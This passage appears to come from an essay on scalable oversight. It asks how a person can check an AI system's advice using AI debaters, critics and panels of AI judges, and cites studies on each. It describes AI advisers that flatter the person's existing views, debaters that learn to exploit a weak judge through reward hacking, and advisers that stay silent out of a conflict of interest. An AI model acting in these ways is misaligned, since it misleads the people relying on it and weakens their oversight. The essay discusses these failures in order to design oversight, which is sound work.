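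Carro and colleagues found a related problem when they had panels of seven AI judges deliberate. When all seven were copies of one model, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models with varied personas, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer 11.1% of the time, and those who were wrong corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. A holder who asks three copies of the same assistant for a second opinion may therefore get agreement without much extra evidence.

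Yet debate helped in both human experiments, even though the two debaters were copies of one model. Shared training doesn't stop a model from arguing the other side when told to. The danger is that both copies may leave out the same point. For example, if training has taught both to reassure people about existing care, neither may question whether the assessment should have covered memory.

A more obvious problem is that an adviser made or paid for by the company that runs the AI system has a reason to stay quiet, like a wife's solicitor whose main client is her husband. An adviser trained on the holder's approval may agree with whatever she already thinks. One rewarded for winning debates may learn to exploit her weaknesses as a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that such training will lead to this by default unless designers restrict the debaters. Limiting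 the length of arguments prevented it in the paper's experiments, but short arguments can leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

The holder's adviser must also be capable enough to help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI system propose a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticise or endorse it, and a weaker one judge it. The critic improved judgments in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was involved.

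This is a hypothesis about what makes a critic useful, since the evidence covers only five pairings and no human judges. People can test it before giving a holder an adviser by measuring whether the adviser catches errors she misses and whether she checks what it tells her. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit, so a single independent critique of the system's advice may help almost as much as a full debate, and she is more likely to read it.

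Elasky and colleagues used the same model as proposer and critic, so they didn't test a weak critic against a stronger system. A holder could easily have only a weaker critic if the most capable system is the one that owes her the guarantee. The adviser best able to match that system might be a copy of it, but the copy would miss the same things. An independently trained adviser might notice them but still lose the argument. She could use both, with the copy arguing against the system's advice and the independent adviser looking for what the system and its copy left out.
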